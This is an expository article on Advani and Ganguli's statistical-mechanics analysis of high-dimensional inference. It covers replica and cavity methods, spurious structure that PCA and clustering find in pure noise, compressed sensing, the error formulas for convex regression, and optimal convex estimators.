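# Surya Ganguli's statistical mechanics of high-dimensional inference and data, 2013 to 2016

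## The 2013 review: the replica method and false patterns in high-dimensional data

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that predicts the bulk behaviour of systems with many interacting parts, such as a gas or a magnet, without following each part. Physicists have applied it to learning since the 1980s. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) traces this work back to Hopfield's model of associative memory and the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. Surya Ganguli, of Stanford University's applied physics department, helped bring these methods to data analysis. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) reviewed them for neuroscientists and physicists, and Madhu Advani and Ganguli followed the review with two research papers in 2016. All three concern what can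 be learned from data when there are about as many unknown quantities as measurements.

Textbook statistics mostly assumes that an experimenter picks a few variables in advance and measures them many times, so that the errors average out. Modern instruments instead measure many variables relatively few times. Advani and Ganguli (2016), in *Statistical mechanics of high-dimensional inference*, give the example of electrodes that record 1,000 neurons at once, but for only about 100 trials of any given type. Gene chips can measure about 6,000 yeast genes, but in only about 100 conditions.

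Linear regression shows how a fit can find false patterns in high-dimensional data. Suppose a scientist wants to predict an output y, such as the activity of one neuron, from a list x of P inputs. The model is y = x·s⁰ + ε, where s⁰ is a list of P unknown weights and ε is noise. The scientist uses N measurements of x and y to compute an estimate ŝ of the weights. The training error is the average of (y − x·ŝ)² over these N measurements, and the generalization error is the same average over new measurements. The training error is usually smaller because the fit adapts to chance features of the data used to compute it. When N is no larger than P and the inputs are random, some ŝ matches all N outputs exactly, whatever their values. An unconstrained fit can therefore reach zero training error even when the outputs are pure noise, in which case it has no predictive value.

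The number that governs all this is the measurement density, α = N/P. It is about 0.1 for the thousand neurons. The classical theorems describe the limit in which α goes to infinity. Advani and Ganguli work instead in the high-dimensional regime, where N and P both grow while α stays fixed, so that the data never catch up with the unknowns. (Anyone who turns to the 2013 review will find the letters exchanged, with P points in N dimensions.)

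### The replica method

Many learning procedures choose a parameter vector w by minimizing a sum of penalties, one per data point. A physicist can treat that sum as an energy E(w) and give every possible w the probability e^(−βE(w))/Z, where β is an inverse temperature and Z, the partition function, is the total of e^(−βE(w)) over all w. As β grows, the system cools and the probability concentrates on the w with the lowest energy. The learning procedure returns this same w, so describing the system at low temperature also describes the procedure's output.

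In this picture the data are quenched disorder, meaning randomness that stays fixed while the system settles, like impurities frozen into a metal. Two random data sets lead to different vectors w, but some bulk quantities, such as the error per parameter, are nearly the same for every typical data set once N and P are large. This property, called self-averaging, makes the problem tractable because the average over all data sets then also describes the single data set a researcher has.

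The quantity to average is ln Z, from which the observables follow by differentiation. Averaging Z itself would be easier but misleading, because a few freak data sets can dominate the result. Averaging a logarithm is hard, and the replica method gets around the difficulty with an identity:

$$\ln Z=\lim_{n\to 0}\frac{Z^n-1}{n}$$

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the system, all facing the same data. The copies are independent for any one data set. Averaging over data sets couples them, because whatever data set it is pulls every copy towards the same good parameters. When the data are Gaussian, the coupling depends only on the overlap matrix, Q_ab = (1/P) w^a·w^b, which measures how closely copies a and b point the same way. An integral over n × P parameters collapses into one over an n × n matrix:

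$$\langle Z^n\rangle=\int dQ\;e^{-P\,[E(Q)-S(Q)]}$$

The energy term E(Q) favours copies that agree. The entropy term, S(Q) = ½ Tr log Q, measures how many configurations have a given set of overlaps. It favours copies that point in different directions, because there are far more such configurations. Because P is large, the matrix Q that balances the two terms dominates the integral.

Finding that matrix requires guessing its form. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, treats all copies as equivalent, so every off-diagonal entry of Q equals the same number q. The off-diagonal entries give the distribution of overlaps between two parameter vectors drawn independently from the system, and a single value means that the good parameters all lie in one valley of the energy landscape. Under this assumption, n becomes an ordinary variable in a formula, and one can let it go to zero. This leaves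 one or two equations for q, which is an order parameter, one of the few numbers that summarize the large system.

This calculation is not a proof, and Advani and colleagues call the method "powerful, if non-rigorous". It finds the answer for positive integers n and then continues it to n = 0, with no guarantee that the continuation is unique. It also takes the limit of large P before the limit of small n, although the definition requires the opposite order. Finally, it assumes the form of Q.

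The symmetry assumption can fail badly. The standard example is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick spin glass, a model magnet in which every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. At low temperature, the symmetric solution gives this system a negative entropy, which is impossible when entropy is defined by counting states. The true low-temperature phase has many valleys, nested like the branches of a tree. Multilayer neural networks break the symmetry for a different reason. Training constrains their inputs and outputs but leaves the hidden layer free, so the weights that solve a task form disconnected clusters, one for each internal code that works. The 2016 theory of regression is restricted to convex energies because they have a single valley, which makes the symmetry assumption safe.

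### Patterns in pure noise

The review's most direct lesson for working scientists comes from applying these methods to data with no structure. The data are N points in P dimensions, with every coordinate drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The projections of these points onto a direction w form a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 if w is chosen at random, but not if an algorithm chooses w by looking at the points.

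Advani and colleagues work through three algorithms. Hebbian learning, a simple model of how synapses strengthen, here points w at the centre of mass of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance. 2-means clustering divides the points into two groups around two centres. The simulation uses 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, so α = 2.

| Algorithm | Projection of a point before and after it joins the fit | Appearance of the noise at α = 2 |
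|---|---|---|
| Hebbian learning | z becomes z + 1/√α | mean 0.71 instead of 0 |
| PCA | z becomes (1 + 1/√α) z | standard deviation 1.71 instead of 1 |
| 2-means clustering | z moves away from 0 by 1/√α | two clusters with an empty gap 1.41 wide |

The clustering result is alarming because a scientist who plotted these points along the line between the two centres would see two groups with nothing between them, and would probably start looking for two kinds of cell.

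The explanation comes from the cavity method, a more intuitive relative of the replica calculation. Remove one point from the data and find the best w for all the others. The missing point had no influence on this w, so its projection z is an ordinary draw from a standard Gaussian. Now put the point back and minimize the energy again. The vector w turns a little, and the projection of the returned point moves from z to the value of λ that minimizes

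$$\frac{(\lambda-z)^2}{2\Delta}+V(\lambda)$$

V(λ) is the penalty the algorithm assigns to a point with projection λ. The first term penalizes changing a w that already suited all the other points, and Δ measures how easily w changes. A self-consistency condition fixes Δ, which shrinks as α grows because one extra point changes w less when there is already more data.

For Hebbian learning, the penalty is V(λ) = −λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = z + Δ, and the condition on Δ gives Δ = 1/√α. For PCA, the penalty is −λ², so the minimum is at λ = z/(1 − 2Δ), which equals (1 + 1/√α)z when Δ = 1/(2 + 2√α). For 2-means clustering, the penalty along the line between the centres is −|λ|. Positive projections move up by 1/√α and negative ones move down by the same amount, which leaves a gap of width 2/√α around zero.

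Each of these shifts concerns a single point that is removed from the data and then returned. The choice of point was arbitrary, so the same argument holds for every point, and all the projections shift because each point has pulled the chosen direction slightly towards itself. A new point that was not used in the fit still projects to z, with no shift, stretching or gap. This is again the difference between training error and generalization error, in a setting without any outputs to predict.

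The Hebbian figure is easy to check without replicas. The average of N standard Gaussian points in P dimensions has a squared length of about P/N, so the centre of mass of 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions lies about √0.5, or 0.71, from the origin. The clustering figure is less certain because its penalty has a kink at zero, replica symmetry breaks, and the simulated histogram does not quite match the prediction. Advani and colleagues describe the correction as relatively small and regard the symmetric theory as exact for Hebbian learning and PCA.

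All three effects shrink only as 1/√α. Reducing the false shift of the mean to 0.1 requires α = 100, or 100,000 points in 1,000 dimensions.

The eigenvalues of a data set's covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions. For this noise the true covariance matrix is the identity, with every eigenvalue equal to 1, but the eigenvalues computed from a finite sample spread out. For α above 1 they follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, published in 1967, which in the high-dimensional limit is zero outside the range from (1 − 1/√α)² to (1 + 1/√α)². At α = 2 that range runs from 0.09 to 2.91, and the square root of 2.91 is 1.71, the standard deviation that PCA reports. The review puts the spread around 1 at order 1/α, but this looks like a slip, since its own formula gives about 2/√α on either side when α is large. Even at α = 100 the eigenvalues run from 0.81 to 1.21. The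 upper edge of the range gives a practical test for PCA. In pure noise the largest eigenvalue differs from the edge only by an amount of order P^(−2/3), so an eigenvalue well beyond it is evidence of real structure in the data.

The three illusions in the 2013 review belong to a larger set of patterns that a search can find in noise, and nobody has fully characterized that set. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1984 that when points vastly outnumber dimensions, every low-dimensional projection looks Gaussian. This is no longer true at fixed α. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, derive a replica formula for the full set of possible patterns, but it remains a conjecture. Their proofs concern a set of patterns that a class of fast iterative algorithms can find. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic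 threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, characterize exactly what can be found by a broad class of algorithms, those whose output changes smoothly with the data. They still describe the set of all possible projections as a major open problem.

### Perceptrons and sparse signals

A perceptron's ability to memorize depends on the same kind of illusion. Suppose a perceptron with P weights must learn N random inputs, each with a random label of +1 or −1. In the late 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner studied whether some choice of weights gets every label right by applying statistical mechanics to the space of weights, with the examples as the disorder. If the energy is the number of mistakes, the system at low temperature spreads evenly over all the error-free weight vectors, and 1 − q measures the typical volume they occupy. Each new example shrinks that volume, which reaches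 zero at α = N/P = 2, so a perceptron can store up to two random associations per weight.

The threshold of 2 was known before Gardner's method. Huang and colleagues credit it to Wendel and Cover in the 1960s, and they cite a 2003 proof by Shcherbina and Tirozzi that confirms the replica-symmetric calculation for this model. Gardner's approach also applies to versions of the problem that the earlier arguments did not cover. When the weights may only be +1 or −1, for example, the capacity drops to 0.83. In 2004, Nicolas Brunel and colleagues applied the approach to Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum. They found that when a perceptron with only excitatory synapses works at capacity, most of its weights must be exactly zero. In measurements, about 80 percent of the synapses from granule cells onto Purkinje cells are silent.

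In compressed sensing, the data do contain structure, and an algorithm can recover all of it. The measurements are noise-free but fewer than the unknowns, so infinitely many signals fit them. But the true signal is sparse, with only a fraction f of its P components nonzero. Among the signals that fit, L1 minimization picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, a convex problem that a computer can solve quickly. The replica calculation predicts a sharp phase transition at a critical measurement density α_c(f). Above it, the method recovers the signal exactly, and as the density falls below it, the error rises continuously from zero.

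For small f, the critical density scales as f log(1/f), up to a constant factor. A counting argument shows that no method could manage with many fewer measurements, because describing which components are nonzero takes about P·f·log(1/f) bits and each measurement supplies a roughly constant number of bits. Surprisingly, such a simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit.

Advani and colleagues checked the predicted boundary in simulations with 500 unknowns. They varied α and f in steps of 0.01 and ran the minimization 50 times at each setting. Outside a narrow band around the boundary, either all 50 runs recovered the signal perfectly or none did. The theory also predicts the form of the errors below the boundary. Each estimated component behaves like the true value plus Gaussian noise, pulled towards zero by a fixed amount. If the noisy value is smaller in magnitude than that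 amount, the estimate is exactly zero. In one example, α and f are both 0.2 and the nonzero components are +1 or −1. The noise variance is 1.06 and the pull is 1.43, so the method wrongly sets about 65 percent of the nonzero components to zero.

David Donoho and Jared Tanner had derived the same boundary in 2005 using convex geometry. The replica formula in *A study of the universal threshold in the L1 recovery* (2012) agrees exactly with theirs, though that paper treats the replica method as a heuristic. The agreement is good evidence for the method in this problem. Reeves and Pfister later proved the replica prediction for a related quantity in *The Replica-Symmetric Prediction for Compressed Sensing with Gaussian Matrices is Exact* (2016). Their proof concerns the lowest error that any method could achieve, rather than the error of L1 minimization.

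Most of this material comes from earlier work by others, including the replica and cavity methods, Gardner's capacity, the eigenvalue distribution, and Lootens and van den Broeck's finding that clustering breaks replica symmetry. The analysis of compressed sensing was partly Ganguli's own. It draws on *Statistical mechanics of compressed sensing* (Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2010), which computed the method's typical behaviour and found regularities in its errors, although other groups had published replica analyses in 2009. Advani and colleagues also calculate how far random projections distort distances. For a flat K-dimensional subspace projected onto M random directions, they find a maximal distortion of about √(K/M), which follows from the same upper edge of the eigenvalue range that explains PCA's false variance. The review's other contribution is to present memory, clustering, PCA and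 sparse recovery as one calculation with different energies, so that a reader who has followed one case can follow the rest.

Advani and colleagues treat pure noise as only a baseline. Real data mix structure with noise, so the disorder in the physics problem also has structure. They point to earlier work on PCA for data with a few true directions hidden in noise. As α increases, the eigenvalues for those directions leave the Marchenko–Pastur range one after another, each at a sharp threshold. Below its threshold, a direction does not stand out from the noise at all. The corresponding thresholds for most other methods of analysis were unknown, and in the discussion at the end of the review, Advani and colleagues ask how much data these methods need to find real structure in noise.

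## The 2016 theory: predicting the error of convex regression

In their 2016 paper in *Physical Review X*, Advani and Ganguli answered the review's closing question for the case of linear regression. Their equations predict the typical error of a given fitting method from the measurement density and the distributions of signal and noise.

The model is again y = x·s⁰ + ε, with N measurements and P unknown weights. Each weight comes independently from a known signal distribution and each noise value from a known noise distribution, both with mean zero. The entries of x are independent Gaussians with variance 1/P, so every input vector has length close to 1. Experimenters use roughly this kind of input when they stimulate a sensory neuron with white noise, and s⁰ then describes which stimulus features drive the neuron.

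The fitting methods are M-estimators, which choose the weights by minimizing a sum:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{s}\left[\sum_{\mu=1}^{N}\rho(y^\mu-x^\mu\cdot s)+\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sigma(s_i)\right]$$

The loss ρ penalizes residuals, the gaps between measured and predicted outputs. The penalty σ favours weights that seemed plausible before the experiment. Several standard methods differ only in these two functions:

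| Method | Loss for a residual r | Penalty for a weight s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (ML) | −log probability of r as noise | none |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | −log probability of r as noise | −log probability of s as signal |
| Ridge regression | r²/2 | γs²/2 |
| Lasso | r²/2 | γ times the absolute value of s |

Least squares is ML for Gaussian noise, and with the right γ, ridge regression is MAP for Gaussian signal and noise. The Lasso is MAP for Gaussian noise and a Laplace signal, whose distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Both ρ and σ must be convex so that replica symmetry can safely be assumed and a computer can find the minimum.

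The quantity to predict is q_s, the average of (ŝᵢ − sᵢ⁰)² over the P weights.

### Two problems with one unknown each

The answer uses two constructions from optimization theory. For a function f and a scale λ, the proximal map and the Moreau envelope are

$$p=\mathcal P_\lambda[f](x)=\arg\min_u\left\{f(u)+\frac{(u-x)^2}{2\lambda}\right\},\qquad \mathcal M_\lambda[f](x)=f(p)+\frac{(p-x)^2}{2\lambda}$$

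The proximal map moves x to a point where f is lower, without going far from x. The envelope is the value of the minimum, and is a smoothed lower bound on f. For f(x) = |x| and λ = 1, the proximal map sends 3 to 2, −3 to −2, and everything between −1 and 1 to zero. The envelope is x²/2 between −1 and 1 and |x| − ½ outside, so it stays at or below |x| and rounds off the kink. In general 𝒫(x) = x − λℳ′(x), so a proximal step is also a gradient descent step on the envelope.

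The 2013 review had already used this map, without the name, to find how far a data point's projection shifts when the point joins the fit. The same argument makes sense of the regression theory. Consider a measurement that played no part in the fit. Its residual is the true noise ε plus x·(s⁰ − ŝ), the effect of the errors in the weights on a fresh random input. This second term is Gaussian with variance q_s. Now add the measurement to the data and fit again. The weights adjust to it a little, and its residual shrinks to

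$$\hat\epsilon=\mathcal P_{\lambda_\rho}[\rho](\epsilon_{q_s}),\qquad \epsilon_{q_s}=\epsilon+\sqrt{q_s}\,z_\epsilon$$

where z_ε is a standard Gaussian. Each weight has a matching problem. Once the fit has accounted for all the other weights, the data amount to a single noisy reading of this one, with Gaussian noise of some variance q_d. The penalty then pulls the reading towards more plausible values:

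$$\hat s=\mathcal P_{\lambda_\sigma}[\sigma](s_{q_d}),\qquad s_{q_d}=s^0+\sqrt{q_d}\,z_s$$

For the Lasso, this pull is the fixed shift towards zero that appeared in compressed sensing.

A problem with P unknowns has become two problems with one unknown each, and four order parameters describe them: the noise variances q_s and q_d and the scales λ_ρ and λ_σ. Four self-consistency equations fix their values. Angle brackets denote averages over signal, noise and the extra Gaussians, and primes denote derivatives with respect to the blurred value:

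$$q_s=\langle(\hat s-s^0)^2\rangle,\qquad q_d=\frac{\langle \mathcal M'_{\lambda_\rho}[\rho](\epsilon_{q_s})^2\rangle}{\alpha\,\langle \mathcal M''_{\lambda_\rho}[\rho](\epsilon_{q_s})\rangle^2}$$

$$\langle\hat s'\rangle=\frac{\lambda_\rho}{\lambda_\sigma},\qquad \langle\hat\epsilon'\rangle=1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\frac{\lambda_\rho}{\lambda_\sigma}$$

The equation for q_s sets the error in the one-weight problem equal to the error that blurs the residuals. The equation for q_d closely resembles the classical formula for the squared error of an M-estimator with one unknown and large N, which is ⟨ρ′(ε)²⟩ / (N⟨ρ″(ε)⟩²). In high dimensions, α replaces N, the Moreau envelope replaces the loss, and the noise has an extra Gaussian blur because all the other weights are uncertain too.

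The last two equations combine into N⟨1 − ε̂′⟩ = P⟨ŝ′⟩. Both sides equal the effective number of parameters that the fit uses. Without a penalty, ŝ′ = 1, so this number is P. For the Lasso, it is the number of nonzero weights in the fit.

The solution also gives the prediction errors. The generalization error, ⟨ε²⟩ + q_s, is the average squared residual of a measurement before the fit includes that measurement. The training error, ⟨ε̂²⟩, is the average squared residual afterwards. A proximal map always brings points closer together, so the training error is smaller.

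### Least squares without a penalty

For ρ(x) = x²/2 and no penalty, the equations take only a few lines to solve. The proximal map divides the residual by 1 + λ_ρ. With σ = 0 the weight estimate is simply the noisy reading, so q_s = q_d and λ_ρ = λ_σ. The condition on ε̂′ becomes 1/(1 + λ_ρ) = 1 − 1/α, which gives λ_ρ = 1/(α − 1). The equation for q_d becomes q_s = (⟨ε²⟩ + q_s)/α, so q_s = ⟨ε²⟩/(α − 1). The two prediction errors follow:

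$$\mathcal E^{\text{gen}}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\langle\epsilon^2\rangle,\qquad \mathcal E^{\text{train}}=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\langle\epsilon^2\rangle$$

With ten measurements per unknown (α = 10), the generalization error is 1.11 times the noise variance and the training error is 0.9 times, a difference that hardly matters. At α = 2 the figures are 2 and 0.5. At α = 1.1 they are 11 and 0.09, so the fit looks excellent on its own data, but its error on new data is 121 times larger. As α falls towards 1, the training error goes to zero and the generalization error goes to infinity.

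The training and prediction errors move in opposite directions because the regression fits part of the noise as if it were signal. This shrinks the training residuals but adds error to the weights, which makes later predictions worse. A scientist who knows α can estimate the prediction error by multiplying the training error by (α/(α − 1))².

Readers can also check the least-squares case without replicas. For Gaussian inputs, a textbook result gives the average error per weight as exactly P/(N − P − 1) times the noise variance, which tends to the same limit.

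### Ridge regression and its three regimes

Ridge regression keeps the error finite. Its penalty γs²/2 shrinks every weight by a constant factor. If γ is very large, the estimate stays at zero, and if γ is zero, the method reduces to least squares. The best value is γ = 1/SNR, where SNR is the variance of a weight divided by the variance of the noise, so the best penalty is weaker when the data are less noisy.

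At this value, the four equations reduce to two:

$$q_d=\frac{\langle\epsilon^2\rangle+q_s}{\alpha},\qquad q_s=\frac{\langle s^2\rangle\,q_d}{\langle s^2\rangle+q_d}$$

Let q̄ = q_s/⟨s²⟩ be the fraction of the signal's variance that the estimate fails to explain, and let φ = 1/SNR. Eliminating q_d leaves the quadratic equation q̄² + (φ + α − 1)q̄ − φ = 0, whose positive solution is

$$\bar q=\frac{1-\alpha-\phi+\sqrt{(\phi+\alpha-1)^2+4\phi}}{2}$$

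The penalty helps most near α = 1. At α = 1.01 and an SNR of 100, least squares has an error as large as the signal's variance, so guessing zero for every weight would do equally well. Tuned ridge regression leaves 9 percent of the variance unexplained.

The value of cleaner data depends strongly on α:

| α | Unexplained at SNR 100 | Unexplained at SNR 10,000 | Formula for high SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
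| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 − α |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 1/√SNR |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 0.00010 | 1/(SNR(α − 1)) |

Reducing the noise variance by a factor of 100 cuts the error by a factor of 100 at α = 2, by only a factor of 10 at α = 1, and hardly at all at α = 0.5.

Advani and Ganguli explain the three regimes with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which the 2013 review used to describe false variance in noise. Let X be the N × P matrix of inputs. Each eigenvalue ℓ of XᵀX measures how strongly the data constrain the weights along one direction. Ridge regression fails to explain a fraction 1/(1 + ℓ·SNR) of the variance in that direction, and q̄ is the average of these fractions over all P directions.

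When α = 0.5, half the eigenvalues are exactly zero, because 500 measurements cannot probe 1,000 directions. Reducing the noise does not lower the error in the unprobed directions. The other eigenvalues all lie above 0.086, so their contribution to the error vanishes as the SNR grows, leaving an error of 0.5. When α = 2, there are no zeros and the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.17, so the error in every direction falls in proportion to 1/SNR. The gap between zero and the rest of the spectrum closes only at α = 1, where the density of eigenvalues rises as ℓ^(−1/2) near zero. At an SNR of 100, about 6 percent of the directions then have eigenvalues below 1/100, and more than half the variance in each of them stays unexplained. Increasing the SNR a hundredfold reduces this share of directions only tenfold, so the error falls as the inverse square root of the SNR.

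The ridge formula also shows that, at a given SNR and α, the best achievable error is largest when signal and noise are both Gaussian. The error of tuned ridge regression depends on the signal and noise distributions only through the SNR. If both are Gaussian, ridge regression gives the posterior mean, and no method has a smaller mean squared error. If either has another shape, ridge regression still reaches the same error, and a different method may do better. This argument does not depend on the replica method, because the eigenvalue formula is exact for any input matrix.

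Advani and Ganguli simulated ridge regression at α = 0.9, 1 and 1.1, with √(NP) fixed at 300 and 80 trials. The results followed the predicted curves both when the signal and noise were Gaussian and when they were Laplace-distributed. Since the error of ridge regression has an exact formula, this mostly tests whether a few hundred unknowns are close enough to infinitely many. Laplace noise with the absolute value as the loss is a harder test of the replica equations. The predicted training and generalization errors also agreed with simulations of this case, which used 100 random data sets and a √(NP) of 250.

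### Proofs for Gaussian inputs

The replica calculation agrees with simulations, but it is not a proof. Mathematicians had proved parts of the result before 2016. El Karoui (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, derived the corresponding equations for smooth convex losses with a ridge penalty. The proof leaves out one measurement, then one predictor, and bounds the effect on the fit, an approach similar to the cavity method but rigorous. A few weeks earlier, David Donoho and Andrea Montanari had announced a different proof for fits without a penalty, based on approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose error at each step follows from a few scalar equations.

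Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi (2016), in *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions*, then proved a formula for the error under general convex losses and penalties, given mild technical conditions. They start from Yehoram Gordon's 1988 inequality, which compares an optimization problem with a large Gaussian matrix to a much simpler one with only two Gaussian vectors. The inequality bounds the original problem from one side, and convexity makes the bound tight. The error then comes from an optimization over four numbers, in which the loss and the penalty appear only through averages of their Moreau envelopes. Setting the derivatives to zero gives Advani and Ganguli's four equations in different notation.

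The theorem does not require a smooth loss, and with absolute-value loss it covers Cauchy noise, which has infinite variance. In simulations by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the limiting formula was accurate with a few hundred unknowns and sometimes with a few tens. The replica step is therefore no longer a reason to doubt the predicted error for convex regression with independent Gaussian inputs.

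### When the inputs are not Gaussian

The assumption that the inputs are Gaussian and independent is a more serious limitation. An experimenter can generate white noise that satisfies it, but the expression levels of genes do not.

Changing the shape of the distribution has little effect on the results as long as the entries of x stay independent. El Karoui's 2013 proof already allowed non-Gaussian entries, though under strong conditions. Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, proved that ridge regression, the Lasso and robust regression behave as they do for Gaussian inputs with the same mean and variance, a property called universality. For robust regression, the entries need only slightly more than six finite moments. The proofs require that no single weight has a very large error, because the distribution of one dominant input could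 otherwise affect the distribution of the predictions.

When inputs are correlated, the error of a penalized fit depends on their whole covariance matrix, even if everything is Gaussian. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that a small set of equations then no longer describes the error. The matrix is also hard to estimate reliably, because at fixed α there are too few data.

Inputs can also be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose each input vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random factor, as when the contrast of a stimulus varies from trial to trial. A large factor scales up every entry at once. Statisticians call such inputs elliptical. El Karoui (2018) analysed ridge-penalized robust regression for them in *On the impact of predictor geometry on the performance*. The error depends on the factor's distribution as well as the covariance. *Asymptotics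 For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* (2016), which El Karoui co-wrote, concludes that studies limited to Gaussian-like inputs are "of very limited statistical interest".

Least squares at α = 2 gives an idea of the size of the effect when the squared factor τ is 0.2 for half the measurements and 1.8 for the rest, so that its average is still 1. The error per weight is c times the noise variance, where c solves ⟨τc/(1 + τc)⟩ = 1/α. If τ is always 1, then c = 1, which agrees with the earlier formula. With the mixture, c is 1.67. The covariance is the same in both cases, but the error rises because the low-contrast trials carry little information and the high-contrast trials do not make up for it. El Karoui's objection is therefore strong against applying the Gaussian formulas directly to such data, but weaker against the general approach, because the calculation still works once it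 includes the distribution of τ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also note that their method of proof extends to elliptical inputs.

Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, show that the Gaussian formulas hold for a much wider range of inputs and losses, including non-convex ones, if x·ŝ is approximately Gaussian, where x is a new input and ŝ is the vector of fitted weights. The training error then depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs, and under further conditions so does the generalization error. In one of their counterexamples, the components of x are independent and equal to +1 or −1, and the loss is zero when the prediction is exactly +1 or −1. Giving all the weight to one component makes the loss zero on every data point. With Gaussian inputs and enough data, no weight vector of the same length achieves this.

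Recent work has found failures of this kind in more realistic models. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies random features, a simplified neural network that passes d inputs through a fixed random layer and fits only the output weights. Earlier proofs had shown that a Gaussian model predicts the error correctly when the numbers of features and measurements both grow in proportion to d. Wen and colleagues let both grow as d² instead. In that case, if the output depends on only a few directions in the input, the Gaussian prediction is wrong unless the training loss and the test loss are both quadratic. Adding a few non-Gaussian features to the Gaussian model makes its predictions correct again.

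Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) also find that the quadratic loss is an exception, in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*. One of their simulations uses 50 measurements and 30 independent inputs, each with a two-peaked distribution. With a quadratic loss, the Gaussian model predicts the generalization error correctly even though the predictions x·ŝ are visibly non-Gaussian. It fails when the loss also includes an absolute-value term. This does not contradict Han and Shen, because their conditions limit how far a fit can go wrong on any one weight, and a weighted sum of many independent inputs is nearly Gaussian unless a few inputs have much of the total weight.

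With the squared loss, too, the Gaussian formula holds only for some inputs. Yaakoubi and colleagues assume that the length of the input vector varies little between measurements, which rules out random factors like τ. Han and Shen construct uncorrelated but dependent inputs for which the formula fails even for least squares, because the eigenvalues of XᵀX do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

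For data that meet their assumption, Yaakoubi and colleagues replace the single Gaussian in the residual problem with a Gaussian plus the projection of the real inputs onto the average fitted weights. In a test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, predictions that assumed Gaussian scores did not match the measured error. The corrected equations still depend partly on a conjecture that extends the Gaussian comparison theorem to non-Gaussian data.

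## The best convex estimator, and when it matches Bayesian inference

The four equations of the 2016 theory give the error of any convex loss and penalty, so they can be used to find the pair with the smallest error. Advani and Ganguli found this pair for a large class of signal and noise distributions. For that class, the best convex method is as accurate as full Bayesian inference, which no method can beat.

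### The best loss without a penalty

The classical limit on accuracy is the Cramér–Rao bound, which dates from the 1940s. An unbiased estimate of one unknown from N measurements has a mean squared error of at least 1/(N J[ε]), where J[ε] is the Fisher information of the noise. If E(ε) is the negative log probability of the noise, then J[ε] = ⟨E′(ε)²⟩. Fisher information is high when the noise density changes steeply, because a small shift in the unknown then changes the data noticeably. Maximum likelihood reaches the bound as N goes to infinity.

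The high-dimensional version follows from the equation for q_d. Without a penalty, q_s and q_d are the same number q, which equals ⟨ℳ′²⟩/(α⟨ℳ″⟩²). The averages are over the blurred noise ε_q. Let E_q be the negative log density of ε_q. Integration by parts gives ⟨ℳ″⟩ = ⟨ℳ′E_q′⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of this is at most ⟨ℳ′²⟩J[ε_q]. So q is at least 1/(αJ[ε_q]), with equality when ℳ′ is proportional to E_q′. The smallest possible error solves

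$$q=\frac{1}{\alpha\,J[\epsilon_q]}$$

This is the classical bound with α in place of N and the blurred noise in place of ε. Blurring always lowers Fisher information, so the error is larger in high dimensions.

For Gaussian noise, the equation gives the least-squares error found earlier. A Gaussian's Fisher information is one over its variance, so J[ε_q] = 1/(⟨ε²⟩ + q). The equation becomes q = (⟨ε²⟩ + q)/α, so q = ⟨ε²⟩/(α − 1). For any other noise, the best estimator's error lies between 1/((α − 1)J[ε]) and the least-squares value.

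With Laplace noise, ML minimizes the sum of absolute residuals. When α is very large, it needs only half as many measurements as least squares for the same accuracy. At α = 2, however, it is less accurate than least squares, which ignores the noise distribution. Solving the equations gives an error per weight of about 1.2 times the noise variance for ML, exactly 1 for least squares and about 0.91 for the best convex loss. Knowing the noise distribution therefore helps much less at α = 2 than in the classical limit.

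Derek Bean, Peter Bickel, Noureddine El Karoui and Bin Yu had already derived the optimal loss for regression without a penalty in 2013. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that this derivation relied on heuristic arguments and simulations, but Donoho and Montanari, and separately El Karoui, soon proved error formulas of the kind it used. Advani and Ganguli cite all three works and describe their own calculation as a new derivation of the same results. They added the optimal penalty, which the earlier work had left open.

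### Adding the best penalty

With a penalty, the noise problem and the signal problem each have a best solution. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still gives the smallest q_d for a given q_s. For a given q_d, the best estimate of a weight from its noisy reading is the posterior mean, the average of all possible values weighted by their probability given the reading. The smallest error therefore solves two equations:

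$$q_d=\frac{1}{\alpha\,J[\epsilon_{q_s}]},\qquad q_s=\left\langle\left(s^0-\langle s\mid s_{q_d}\rangle\right)^2\right\rangle$$

Advani and Ganguli show that no convex loss and penalty can do better than this, whatever the distributions of signal and noise.

To reach the limit, the proximal map of the penalty has to equal the posterior mean. A classical identity makes this possible. If x is a value of s⁰ plus Gaussian noise of variance q, the posterior mean is x − qE′_{s,q}(x), where E_{s,q} is the negative log density of the blurred signal. A proximal map has the same form, x − λℳ′(x). The two agree if λ = q and the Moreau envelope of the penalty is E_{s,q}. The same reasoning applies to the loss, with the blurred noise in place of the blurred signal. It remains to find functions with these envelopes, and inverting the envelope gives

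$$\rho^{\text{opt}}=-\mathcal M_{q_s}\left[-E_{\epsilon,q_s}\right],\qquad \sigma^{\text{opt}}=-\mathcal M_{q_d}\left[-E_{s,q_d}\right]$$

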